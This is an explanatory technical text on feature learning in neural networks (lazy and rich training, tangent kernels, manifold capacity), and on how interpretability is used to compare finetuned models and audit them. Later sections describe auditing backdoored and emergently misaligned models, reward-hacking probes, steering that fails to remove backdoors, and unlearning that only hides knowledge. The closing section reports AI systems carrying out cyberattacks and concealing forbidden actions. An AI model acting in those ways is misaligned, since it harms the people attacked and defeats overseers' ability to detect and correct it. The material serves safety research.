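Some activations, directions and correlations in an untrained network can already look like features, as the tests on randomised copies of BERT showed. One response is to count only what training added, by comparing the network before and after training. By that standard, a neuron that already responded to stripes with its random starting weights is not a learned feature, even if the trained network uses it.

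We could compare the weights, the activations or the similarity kernel before and after training, and these can give different answers. A network's output can change a lot while each hidden neuron hardly changes. This is the *lazy* training mentioned earlier. Theorists call training *rich* if it reshapes the representation for the task.

### The neural tangent kernel

The most common test of laziness uses the *neural tangent kernel*. Let θ stand for all the weights, and let ∇_θ f(x) list how fast the output on input x changes with each weight. The kernel is the dot product of two such lists:

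Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′)

Suppose a network's stripe score for a zebra photograph x′ is too low by e. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes each weight by ηe times its slope on x′, so the score for any other photograph x changes by about

Δf(x) ≈ η e Θ(x, x′)

The kernel Θ determines how much correcting the score for one photograph changes the scores for others. Correcting the zebra's score also raises a tiger's score if Θ is large for the two photographs, but the tiger's score barely changes if Θ is near zero.

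*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proves that this kernel stays constant during training if the hidden layers are infinitely wide and each layer's sums are divided by √N. We can then predict the whole course of training from the initial kernel, without looking at any hidden neuron. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines lazy learning as training with a constant kernel and rich learning as training with a changing one.

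Each weight contributes one function of the input to the kernel, the slope of the output with respect to that weight. If the output is (1/√N) Σ_i a_i h_i(x), the slope for the readout weight a_i is h_i(x)/√N, which is the activation of neuron i, rescaled. The kernel's features therefore include the neurons' activations, along with a similar function for every incoming weight. In lazy training these functions are fixed from the start, and the network learns only how much of each to use.

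### How far each neuron has to move

A small calculation shows how a network can learn without noticeably changing its neurons. Take N = 10,000 linear neurons, an input x = 1, and the output

f = (1/√N) Σ_i a_i h_i, where h_i = w_i x

Every w_i and a_i starts at random as +1 or −1. Suppose the output is too low, and let c be the learning rate times the error. The slope of f is a_i/√N for the incoming weight w_i and w_i/√N for the readout weight a_i, so one step of gradient descent gives

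Δw_i = c a_i/√N and Δa_i = c w_i/√N

With c = 0.5, each activation moves by 0.5/100 = 0.005, upwards if its readout weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. The product a_i Δh_i is therefore +0.005 for every neuron. The 10,000 products add up to 50, which raises the output by 0.5 after division by √N = 100. The changes in the readout weights add another 0.5 in the same way, so the output rises by 1 although no activation has changed by more than half a percent. If the activations had moved by the same amounts in random directions, their contributions would mostly have cancelled and changed the output by only about 0.005.

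Now divide by N instead of √N:

f = (1/N) Σ_i a_i h_i

The output is now an average over neurons, so if each activation moves by 0.005, the output changes by only 0.005. The activations have to move by 0.5 on average to raise the output by 0.5. Gradient descent achieves this with a learning rate N times as large, which makes up for the smaller slopes.

| | Readout with 1/√N | Readout with 1/N |
|---|---|---|
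| Typical size of the output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Rise in the output | 1 | 1 |
| Change in each activation | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Change in the similarity K(x, x), which starts at 1 | about 0.0001 | about 0.25 |
| Tangent kernel, allowing for the learning rate | 2 → 2.00 | 2 → 2.5 |

In general, each activation in the 1/√N network moves by order 1/√N. All N movements push the output the same way, so they sum to order √N. The readout divides this sum by √N, so the output changes by order 1. Jacot and colleagues also note, in a remark on their proof, that the change in individual activations shrinks with width while their collective change remains significant.

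Measuring one neuron can therefore miss what a 1/√N network has learned. Training changed the activation here by only 0.005, while an activation typically varies by order 1 from one photograph to the next, about 200 times as much. An observer who had saved the original network could detect this change by comparing the same photograph before and after training, but would probably dismiss it. Its effect appears only when we add up many neurons with the right signs, as with the weak stripe signal spread over 10,000 neurons.

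In the 1/N network, a typical neuron would change a lot during training. But the requirement applies to the average over neurons, and a few neurons can account for most of that average change. In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's ReLU networks, three neurons out of 500 produced nearly all the output, so a neuron picked at random would usually not be one of them. Training could also change only the readout weights and leave the activations as they were, but that doesn't happen when both layers train at comparable rates.

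### Feature learning as networks grow wider

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, turned this contrast into a definition. A way of scaling the weights and learning rate allows feature learning if training can change the last hidden layer's activations by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero as the number of neurons grows. They measure the amount by the root mean square over neurons:

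√( (1/N) Σ_i (Δh_i)² )

This is 0.005 in the 1/√N example and 0.5 in the 1/N example. It stays the same if we rotate the layer, so the definition doesn't depend on the neuron basis even though it averages over neurons.

Yang and Hu considered a broad family of scaling rules, excluding those under which the activations blow up or the output never changes. They proved that each remaining rule either allows feature learning or makes an infinitely wide network follow a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof covers networks with tanh or a smooth approximation to ReLU. The result doesn't hold for linear networks, since a linear network with only its first layer trained learns features while following a fixed kernel. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result to adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

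Merely rotating the activations would count as a change by this definition, but it would give a linear readout nothing new to work with. Yang and Hu proved that in their family of rules, whenever training changes the activations by a lasting amount, it can also change the similarity kernel, which rotation alone cannot do.

The distinction matters most when engineers reuse a network. They often train it on one task, discard its readout, and train a new readout on the old activations. The result depends only on the similarity kernel, so the first round of training did not help with the second task if it left that kernel unchanged. Yang and Hu tested this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. The vectors for American cities and states were essentially random in the infinitely wide lazy network, while in the feature-learning networks cities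 and states separated more clearly as the width increased.

Real networks have finite width, so the boundary between the lazy and rich regimes is gradual. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes a scale on which the length of the change in a layer's activation vector grows as N^r, where N is the layer's width and r runs from 0 (lazy) to ½ (rich). The activation vector has a length of order √N, so the relative change is roughly N^(r − ½). Ignoring constant factors, a layer of 10,000 neurons changes by 1% for r = 0, 10% for r = ¼ and 100% for r = ½. As N grows without limit, the relative change vanishes unless r = ½, but a layer of 100 neurons changes by about 10% even at r = 0.

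Researchers also can't tell which case applies from the software's default settings. Yang and Hu found that, under the usual scaling of starting weights, a very wide network needs a learning rate proportional to 1/N to remain stable, which makes it lazy. Karkada observed that such networks train stably anyway at moderate widths and learning rates, and suggested that they may behave much like rich ones. To find out whether a particular network learned features in this sense, researchers have to compare it with its state before training.

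### Small shifts that add up

A layer can also change collectively even when its similarity kernel barely changes for any single pair of inputs. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (Corti, Pacelli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer of N neurons and a readout scaled by 1/√N. It lets the number of training examples P grow in proportion to N, rather than fixing the examples and making the network infinitely wide.

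Like van Meegen and Sompolinsky, they used a Bayesian approach. If weights have a total squared error E on the training data, their probability is multiplied by exp(−E/2T), where T is the *temperature*. For E = 2, this factor is 0.37 at T = 1 but only 0.00005 at T = 0.1. At a temperature near zero, only weights that fit the training data almost perfectly remain probable. At a high temperature, errors lower the probability only slightly, and the probable weights resemble those of an untrained network.

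Label one class of images y = +1 and the other y = −1. At low temperature, Corti and colleagues found that training shifts the average similarity of images μ and ν by about

(g/N) y_μ y_ν

where g is a number of order 1 that depends on the data. Two images of the same class become slightly more alike, and two images of different classes slightly less. There is a further correction of order 1/N, which has little effect in the example below.

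To see how such small shifts matter, take the average activation vector of each class and let D² be the squared distance between them. In terms of similarities,

D² = (4N/P²) Σ_μν y_μ y_ν K(x_μ, x_ν)

Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and 1,000 images, half in each class, and that before training each image has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with every other image. The sum is then 1,000, and D² is 4 × 1,000/1,000² × 1,000 = 4. If g is 1, training shifts each similarity by only 0.001. But every shift has the sign of y_μ y_ν, so all one million terms of the sum rise by 0.001, and D² rises from 4 to 8. Training has doubled the squared distance between the classes, although no similarity has changed by more than about 0.001.

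With the same 1,000 images but a million neurons, D² would start at 4,000 and training would still add only about 4, so the effect disappears in an infinitely wide network.

Corti and colleagues then calculated D² for 1,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10. The distance was greatest at a temperature somewhat above zero. This peak nearly vanished when they assigned the labels at random, and it shrank as the network grew wider relative to the data. They compare a higher temperature to an earlier point in ordinary training. In earlier experiments with gradient descent, the classes first moved apart and then closer together as the network fitted the hardest examples.

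The peak is better evidence of feature learning than the shift in distance. At zero temperature the formula gives a finite shift for *any* labels, including random ones, because a network that fits its training labels separates the images by label whether or not images with the same label have anything in common. Connecting the change to what distinguishes aeroplanes from cars requires the comparison with random labels.

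The size of the effect also depends on the data. Corti and colleagues derive the clean scaling for unstructured random inputs. Images of handwritten zeros resemble each other more than they resemble images of ones, so most of the distance between these classes exists before training.

The average prediction has the same form as that of an infinitely wide network, except for an adjusted temperature. Someone who studied only the average predictions would therefore see no sign that the hidden layer had changed.

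### Does more change mean better features?

If a layer can change without showing it in the predictions, the amount of change may be a poor guide to how useful the learned features are. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested this directly. They measure usefulness by training a network and its fixed tangent kernel on the same m examples and comparing their errors on new data:

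gap(m) = kernel's error − network's error

A large gap suggests that the network learned features that it didn't have at the start.

One of their tasks uses *staircase functions*. The input is a list of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the target is a sum of products such as

z₇ + z₂z₇ + z₀z₂z₇ + …

The products can be ordered so that each includes at least one number that the earlier ones did not, which lets a network learn z₇ first and build on it. With more than about 1,000 training examples, the network's error was orders of magnitude smaller than the kernel's. On CIFAR-10, the kernel performed about as well as the network until about 10,000 examples.

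Göring and colleagues then compared networks trained on the true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Shuffling destroys the relation between an input and its label, so a network can memorise the training set but learn nothing that helps on new data. A measure of useful features should therefore differ between the two kinds of network. The researchers tried measures from three families of definitions.

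| What the definition is based on | What counts as strong feature learning | True against shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel | The kernel differs greatly from its starting point | No clear difference on CIFAR-10; a difference on staircase functions that rescaling removes |
| Similarity kernel of the last hidden layer | A few leading eigenfunctions account for 95% of the network's output | No clear difference on either task |
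| Superposition | Features have dimensions of the layer to themselves | Some difference on staircase functions, but it is hard to interpret |

On staircase functions, the tangent kernel began to change more for true labels than for shuffled ones at about 3,000 examples. But when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, the difference disappeared with no matching change in test error. Scaling up the output generally makes training lazier, because smaller weight changes are enough to fit the labels. A measure that depends so heavily on an arbitrary scaling factor can't reliably predict how well a network does on new data.

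A network still has to change its tangent kernel during training to outperform it. If the kernel stayed exactly constant under gradient descent, the network would make the same predictions as the kernel. But the size of the change does not determine how much the network outperforms the kernel.

The eigenfunction measure failed because a network that has memorised random labels can also produce its output from a few strong patterns. When Göring and colleagues instead counted the eigenfunctions needed to reproduce the *target* function, the count closely tracked test error. That version requires knowing the right answers, so it measures how well the representation fits the task rather than how much the network changed.

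For the superposition family, they adapted a measure from Elhage and colleagues that estimates the share of a dimension each feature has to itself:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here W_i is the direction of feature i and Ŵ_i is the same direction with length 1. For the tiger, bicycle and teapot stored 120 degrees apart in two neurons, each feature gets a share of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a neuron, and the three shares add up to two neurons. With 20,000 examples of a staircase function, the distribution of these shares differed between true and shuffled labels, but it also depended strongly on the output scale. Judging which distribution is better would also require knowing which input features matter. The test loss was clearly better with true labels, at 0.0000002 compared with 6.4 for shuffled ones.

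This is a strong objection to treating change as a sign of quality, but a weaker one to treating it as a sign of learning. A network that memorises shuffled labels has learned the labels of its training set. Yang and Hu's definition doesn't imply that what a network learns will be useful on new data. It is a mistake to conclude that features are good because they changed, or that a network must have poor features because they changed little. Göring and colleagues note that a lazy network can do well if its starting kernel already suits the task.

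On some tasks, though, richness makes a clear difference. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) describes networks that judge whether two symbols are the same. A rich network can give a neuron matching or opposite weights for the two symbols, which lets the network compare symbols it has never seen. A lazy network can't reorganise its weights this way, so it relies on statistical differences between "same" and "different" examples and needs far more training data.

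### Where a representation ends up

Measuring change also ignores how good the representation was to begin with. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, propose looking at how well a layer separates the classes, both before and after training. The activation vectors for all photographs of tigers form a cloud, as do those for zebras, lions and horses. Chou and colleagues ask how few dimensions one could squeeze these clouds into, by random projection, and still separate them into two arbitrary groups with a weighted sum and a threshold. The fewer dimensions this takes for a given number of classes, the higher the layer's *manifold capacity*. An approximate formula is

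capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

where R is the typical radius of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is roughly the number of dimensions in which it spreads.

A network can therefore reach the same capacity in different ways. With R = 1 and D = 10, the capacity is 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to (1 + 4)/10 = 0.5, and reducing the dimension to 4 instead also raises it to (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. In small networks trained on artificial data, Chou and colleagues found that moderately rich training reduced both the radius and the dimension. With still richer training, the dimension fell further but the radius grew, so describing all of these networks as "rich" leaves out how their radius and dimension changed.

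When Chou and colleagues varied a scale factor that controls how rich training is in these networks, capacity also tracked it more closely than the conventional measures did (test accuracy, change in the weights, and the alignment of either kernel with the labels). *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) repeats this experiment at five levels of richness. A related geometric measure ordered all five correctly throughout training, while the weight and kernel measures got the order wrong in some cases. Test accuracy was nearly the same at every level, which also suggests that richness and performance are separate.

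Chou and colleagues also proved a link between capacity and performance, but only in a simplified setting. In a wide network with a fixed random readout, after one step of gradient descent, capacity rises with the learning rate and accuracy rises with capacity. Their measure has an advantage over those that Göring and colleagues criticised because it uses the true classes and, in these experiments, new data. A network that had only memorised shuffled labels should therefore show little increase in capacity. However, capacity describes learning only relative to a task, and it doesn't identify which features the network learned or which neurons carry them.

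The starting point mattered in recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 300 hidden units on standard neuroscience tasks. They varied the rank of the starting weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions it can produce. Low-rank networks changed more during training, so by the usual test they were richer. But all the networks finished with about the same capacity, and the low-rank ones changed more because they started from a worse representation.

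Rich training can also produce qualitatively different representations in networks with the same scaling. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares recurrent networks with ordinary deep ones, using a 1/N readout so that the similarity kernel changes during training. When the training signal was weak, both kinds of network developed the same kernel, which already differed from the initial one. Above a critical strength, the recurrent network's activation vectors at different time steps began to align, but those in the deep network's successive layers did not. Checking only whether the kernel changed would not distinguish these cases.

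More feature learning can make a representation worse for other tasks. Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then froze them and fitted a new linear readout for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the new classes improved at first as the original training became richer, but it dropped sharply in the richest networks, even though accuracy on the original ten classes stayed high. In the richest VGG-11 networks, the clouds for the new classes grew wider, and in the richest ResNet-18 networks they spread into more dimensions.

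## What does the choice of definition change in practice?

In Chou and colleagues' image classifiers, the richest training produced features that worked poorly on new classes. Measuring how much the features had changed would not have helped an engineer who wanted to reuse them. People who inspect language models face the same problem, because a definition of "feature" that suits one of their jobs can cause errors in another. These jobs include switching off parts of a model to learn what those parts do, comparing versions, detecting or changing behaviour, and checking whether a model still contains dangerous knowledge.

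### What ablation can prove

An experimenter silences a neuron, sees no change in the output, and concludes that the layer doesn't hold the information. The layer that spread a weak stripe signal over 10,000 neurons is a simple counterexample. Each activation was 0.03y plus independent noise, and the sum over the layer identified striped photographs 99.9% of the time. With only n neurons still active, the sum is on average 0.03√n standard deviations from zero, which gives these accuracies:

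| What the experimenter removes | Accuracy of the sum |
|---|---|
| nothing | 99.9% |
| 1 neuron | 99.9% |
| 5,000 neurons | 98.3% |
| 9,000 neurons | 82.9% |
| the layer's average activation, subtracted from every neuron | 50% |

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, and each carries the same signal about stripes plus its own noise. An experimenter who treats neurons as features could silence half of them and see almost no effect. Subtracting the layer's average activation from every neuron removes only one direction out of 10,000, but it removes all the information about stripes, because that signal is the same in every neuron. For ablation, it is therefore safer to think of a feature as a direction or a group of neurons. The experimenter still has to find the right one, since deleting a random direction would usually have as little effect as silencing a single neuron.

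Facts in language models are less spread out than this, but they still involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap tested 18 facts in a model with about 460,000 neurons. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their research, 15 of the facts each took between 44 and 273 neurons to remove, or at most about 0.06% of the total. The probability of the right answer fell gradually as they removed more neurons, so most of these neurons would probably have looked unimportant if tested one at a time.

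A wrong answer after ablation doesn't prove that the model has lost the information. When the researchers intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. The choice of another famous Latin American writer suggests that it still had related information. Shone and Dunlap speculate that some hallucinations arise this way, when a model fills a gap in its knowledge with an answer that fits the information it still has.

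The opposite mistake is to assume that a neuron must matter because it responds to only one thing. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on tigers and 1 on other animals has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that responds only to tigers has a selectivity of 1. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's accuracy fell when they silenced a neuron.

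However, overall accuracy can hide a large loss on a single class. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, a drop from 90% to 40% on tigers lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that a neuron's selectivity does little to predict how much silencing it lowers overall accuracy. But they found that silencing one neuron could severely reduce accuracy on particular classes, and that selectivity helped predict these losses. An auditor who looks for a rare but dangerous ability by measuring average performance could miss it for the same reason.

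Ablation also tests a network after training, when it may rely on selective neurons that it could have done without. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised it. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without hurting accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. In another network, trained on a harder dataset, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than two points. Networks can evidently do these tasks without neurons devoted to one class, but these results don't show whether a particular network uses the selective neurons it has. The measure also covers only selectivity for classes, so a neuron that detects stripes would get a low selectivity score if several classes have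 stripes.

Researchers studying language models have since moved towards testing groups of neurons against specific outputs. This can reveal neurons that compensate for one another, like the six that help after "an".

### One dictionary for several versions of a model

The choice of definition matters when comparing two versions of a model, such as two checkpoints (copies saved during training) or the model before and after *finetuning* (further training, for instance to hold conversations). If we define a feature as whatever training changed, a measure such as the change in the similarity kernel gives only the amount of change. Identifying *what* changed requires a list of features that covers both versions.

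Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each version doesn't give such a list. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries differ with the random seed, so a feature might appear in just one version's dictionary by chance. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) cites this result as a reason not to track features by matching separate dictionaries.

A *crosscoder* avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for all versions at once. For versions A and B, it takes the activations that both produce on the same text and computes a single list of coefficients:

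f = ReLU(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b)

It then rebuilds each version's activations from that list:

ĥ_A = Σ_i f_i d_i,A + b_A and ĥ_B = Σ_i f_i d_i,B + b_B

Feature i has the same coefficient f_i in both versions but a separate direction in each, d_i,A and d_i,B. If d_i,A has near-zero length and d_i,B does not, the feature appears to exist only in version B. With more checkpoints, researchers can plot the direction's length against training time to see when a feature emerges, strengthens or fades.

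In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Most features began to form around the same point, and more complex ones emerged later. They relate this pattern to two phases, which they call statistical learning and feature learning. They also found causal connections between the growth of features and the model's performance on later tasks.

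The length of a direction indicates how much a feature contributes to the activations, but not whether the model uses it for a given task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore also estimated how much worse each checkpoint would do at a task without the feature. The task was subject–verb agreement, and they measured performance by the difference in log probability between the wrong and right verbs. A feature's score for a checkpoint is the size of its effect at that checkpoint as a share of its total effect across all checkpoints.

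In Pythia 1B, accuracy on a grammar benchmark rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

| What the feature detects | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
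| the fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models gradually build more abstract features from those tied to particular words or languages. The "man" feature doesn't fit a steady progression, since it mattered early, hardly at all at 4 billion tokens, and again at the end.

These scores are shares, so a feature with a tiny effect at one checkpoint and none at the others would score 1, 0 and 0. Bayazit and colleagues reduced this problem by examining only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. The crosscoders also lose some information. Replacing a model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction of them usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2, but a rise of 0.2 is equivalent to multiplying the probability of every correct next token by 0.82.

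### Features that only seem new

A crosscoder can also attribute a feature to the wrong version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced two such errors to the penalty that keeps coefficients sparse in the original design. The penalty multiplies each coefficient by the combined length of the feature's directions.

Suppose finetuning strengthens an existing feature, so that on the relevant texts it has a strength of 0.2 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. If the crosscoder reconstructs it with strengths v and u, it minimises

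(0.2 − v)² + (1 − u)² + λ(v + u)

The best value of u is 1 − λ/2, and the best value of v is 0.2 − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, u is 0.8 and v is 0. The crosscoder therefore represents the feature as unique to the chat model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

The other error is *latent decoupling*. If a feature has a strength of 1 in both models, the crosscoder can represent it as one shared feature, with a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ, or as two features, each belonging to one model, with a penalty of λ + λ = 2λ. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, in which one feature seemed unique to the base model and the other to the chat model, but the two had identical directions.

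To detect these errors, they calculated how much they would have to scale the contribution of a feature's chat direction to fit each model's actual activations. In the shrinkage example, the crosscoder's version of the feature has a strength of 0.8, so the best scale is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the base model and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the chat model. The ratio of these scales, 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, recovers the true relative strength. A genuinely new feature would have a ratio near zero.

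They applied this test to crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original design identified 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most failed the test. BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of texts instead of penalising length, largely avoided both errors. It has no penalty to shrink a direction, and representing a shared feature twice would use up two of the fixed number of places. *Learning to Read Out* also leaves the lengths unpenalised when it tracks the weights that turn a model's final activations into a score for each word.

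Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features mattered by adding their chat contributions to the base model's activations and running this hybrid through the chat model's remaining layers. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 features whose directions were longest in the chat model relative to the base model. Over the first few tokens of a response, the more chat-specific half of these features closed 50% of the gap between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, while the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, relative length didn't predict which features mattered.

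Many of the surviving features were interpretable. One activated strongly on "When were you scared?", which asks the model about itself, and much less on "When are people scared?" Another responded to false statements by the user. But adding all the crosscoder's features closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses, and adding only the part it had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. An auditor who examined only the crosscoder's features could therefore miss much of what finetuning changed.

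A more fundamental problem is that a crosscoder can't distinguish a direction that finetuning created from one that already existed but now activates on different texts. Minder and colleagues list this as an open challenge. The distinction matters to anyone who defines a feature by what training changed, because a model can acquire new behaviour by using an old feature in a new situation.

### Comparing a finetuned model neuron by neuron

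Finetuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron in the finetuned model has an obvious counterpart in the base model, and researchers can compare them without a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap used this correspondence to study models that researchers had deliberately given problematic behaviours. Some had *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Others showed *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally, or *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired during pretraining.

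They then tested whether this could help an auditor that didn't know what a model had been finetuned for. They used 68 adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Fifty-eight had a hidden behaviour and ten were controls. The auditor, an AI model called Claude Opus 5.5, examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools. 新智元 reports the results.

| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
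|---|---|
| the model's outputs | 40% |
| the above, plus steering along the direction that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| all of the above, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One adapter made the model bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times.

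The auditor still had the directional tool when it received the neuron readings, so the 14-point improvement means that the neurons supplied something useful that the direction did not. It doesn't mean that neurons are better than directions. The researchers also knew what each adapter did, and Claude Opus 5.5 graded the audits using descriptions of the training, which nobody would have for a real model of unknown history.

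Comparing neurons works much less well when the two networks don't share their starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a neuron in one network that had no single counterpart in a second network trained to imitate the first. One neuron in the second network detected the same thing, an opening bracket before a citation, but pushed the output in a different direction. That neuron contributed −6.2 along the original neuron's output direction, while the second network's total was +1.8. The largest positive contributions came from neurons for dashes, commas and line breaks, and digits. Someone who searched for the matching neuron would have chosen one that worked against the effect they were trying to explain.

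Neurons are a good unit for comparing a model with its finetuned version, as long as finetuning mostly reuses them. Between checkpoints far apart in pretraining, a neuron may come to detect something different, as one did when it went from detecting "iy" to detecting "do it yourself". A crosscoder is safer for comparing such checkpoints because it can follow a feature even if the feature moves to other neurons.

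### Detecting harmful text and steering a model

A monitor for harmful text needs a quantity that separates harmful from harmless text, whether or not the model uses that quantity. If developers have plenty of labelled examples, a learned direction has an advantage over a single neuron. In the earlier two-neuron example, neuron 1 was the stripe signal plus brightness, and neuron 2 was brightness alone. If the signal is +1 or −1 and brightness is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sign of neuron 1 matches the signal 84% of the time. A probe that subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 always matches it, because the subtraction removes brightness.

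Labels aren't always available, especially for a new kind of misuse. Shone and Dunlap therefore used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose relevant neurons without labels. They based the choice on the passages that activated each neuron most, an automatic description of the neuron, and a readout from the J-lens. The J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, translates a neuron's output vector into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

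Trained probes can also take very little compute to run. In an 8-billion-parameter model whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, a probe uses 4,096 multiplications per token, about one two-millionth of what the model uses. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes built to detect *reward hacking* in real time. In reward hacking, an AI system gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, and Goodfire found a clear signal of it in the models' activations.

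Steering requires a direction that changes the output when researchers add it to the activations:

h → h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets how strongly to push. A neuron's fixed output vector is already such a direction. Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the model normally adds the vector only when something in the text activates the neuron, though researchers can add it at any time. Steering with these vectors worked about as well as trained methods, even though the same kind of neuron usually did worse than trained classifiers at detection. One likely reason is that detection depends on everything that activates the neuron, including irrelevant properties such as brightness in the example, while steering uses only its output vector.

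A direction that is good for detection can also fail at steering. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a steering direction from six questions Anthropic had used for backdoor-detection probes, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, though someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A developer who judged a steering direction by its accuracy as a probe, or by a multiple-choice score, could therefore leave the backdoor in place or make the model worse.

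### Checking that knowledge is gone

Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous material, a process called *unlearning*. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that unlearning may be closer to suppression than removal.

The simplest way to check whether information has been removed from a model is to ask it questions, but a wrong answer shows only that the information no longer reaches the output. An auditor has to examine the hidden layers to find out whether the information is still there, and the result depends on what the auditor counts as a feature.

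If the auditor counts neurons, finding a few relevant ones silent isn't enough, because the facts discussed above typically involved dozens or hundreds. In the stripe layer, an experimenter would have to silence all but about 71 of the 10,000 neurons to bring the accuracy of the sum down to 60%. Backups make the audit harder, because a neuron that contributes little while others are working can take over once they stop. Deleting more neurons to be safe can damage other knowledge, since many of them serve several purposes. Removing the "John" neuron to suppress knowledge of password cracking, for example, could also damage knowledge of the Bible.

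Defining features as directions helps if the information lies along one direction, as it did in the stripe layer, where removing that direction left nothing to recover. But a linear probe can miss information that depends on neurons jointly, like the product of two units in the earlier example.

A more flexible probe would catch such cases, but it may learn the answers from its own training data, and the auditor would then wrongly conclude that the model still has the knowledge. Testing the probe on facts that it can't infer from its training data reduces this risk. Even then, a negative result shows only something limited, such as that no probe of a certain kind recovered these facts from these layers. The claim that knowledge is gone, like the claim that a layer represents stripes, therefore has to specify which readouts are allowed.

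### What laboratories rely on

A complete account of a model's mechanisms would make many of these checks unnecessary, and for years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to produce one. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

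Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the change. First, models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may become a less effective way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning. Second, AI systems have already misbehaved seriously, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to such behaviour, even if they can't explain every neuron involved.

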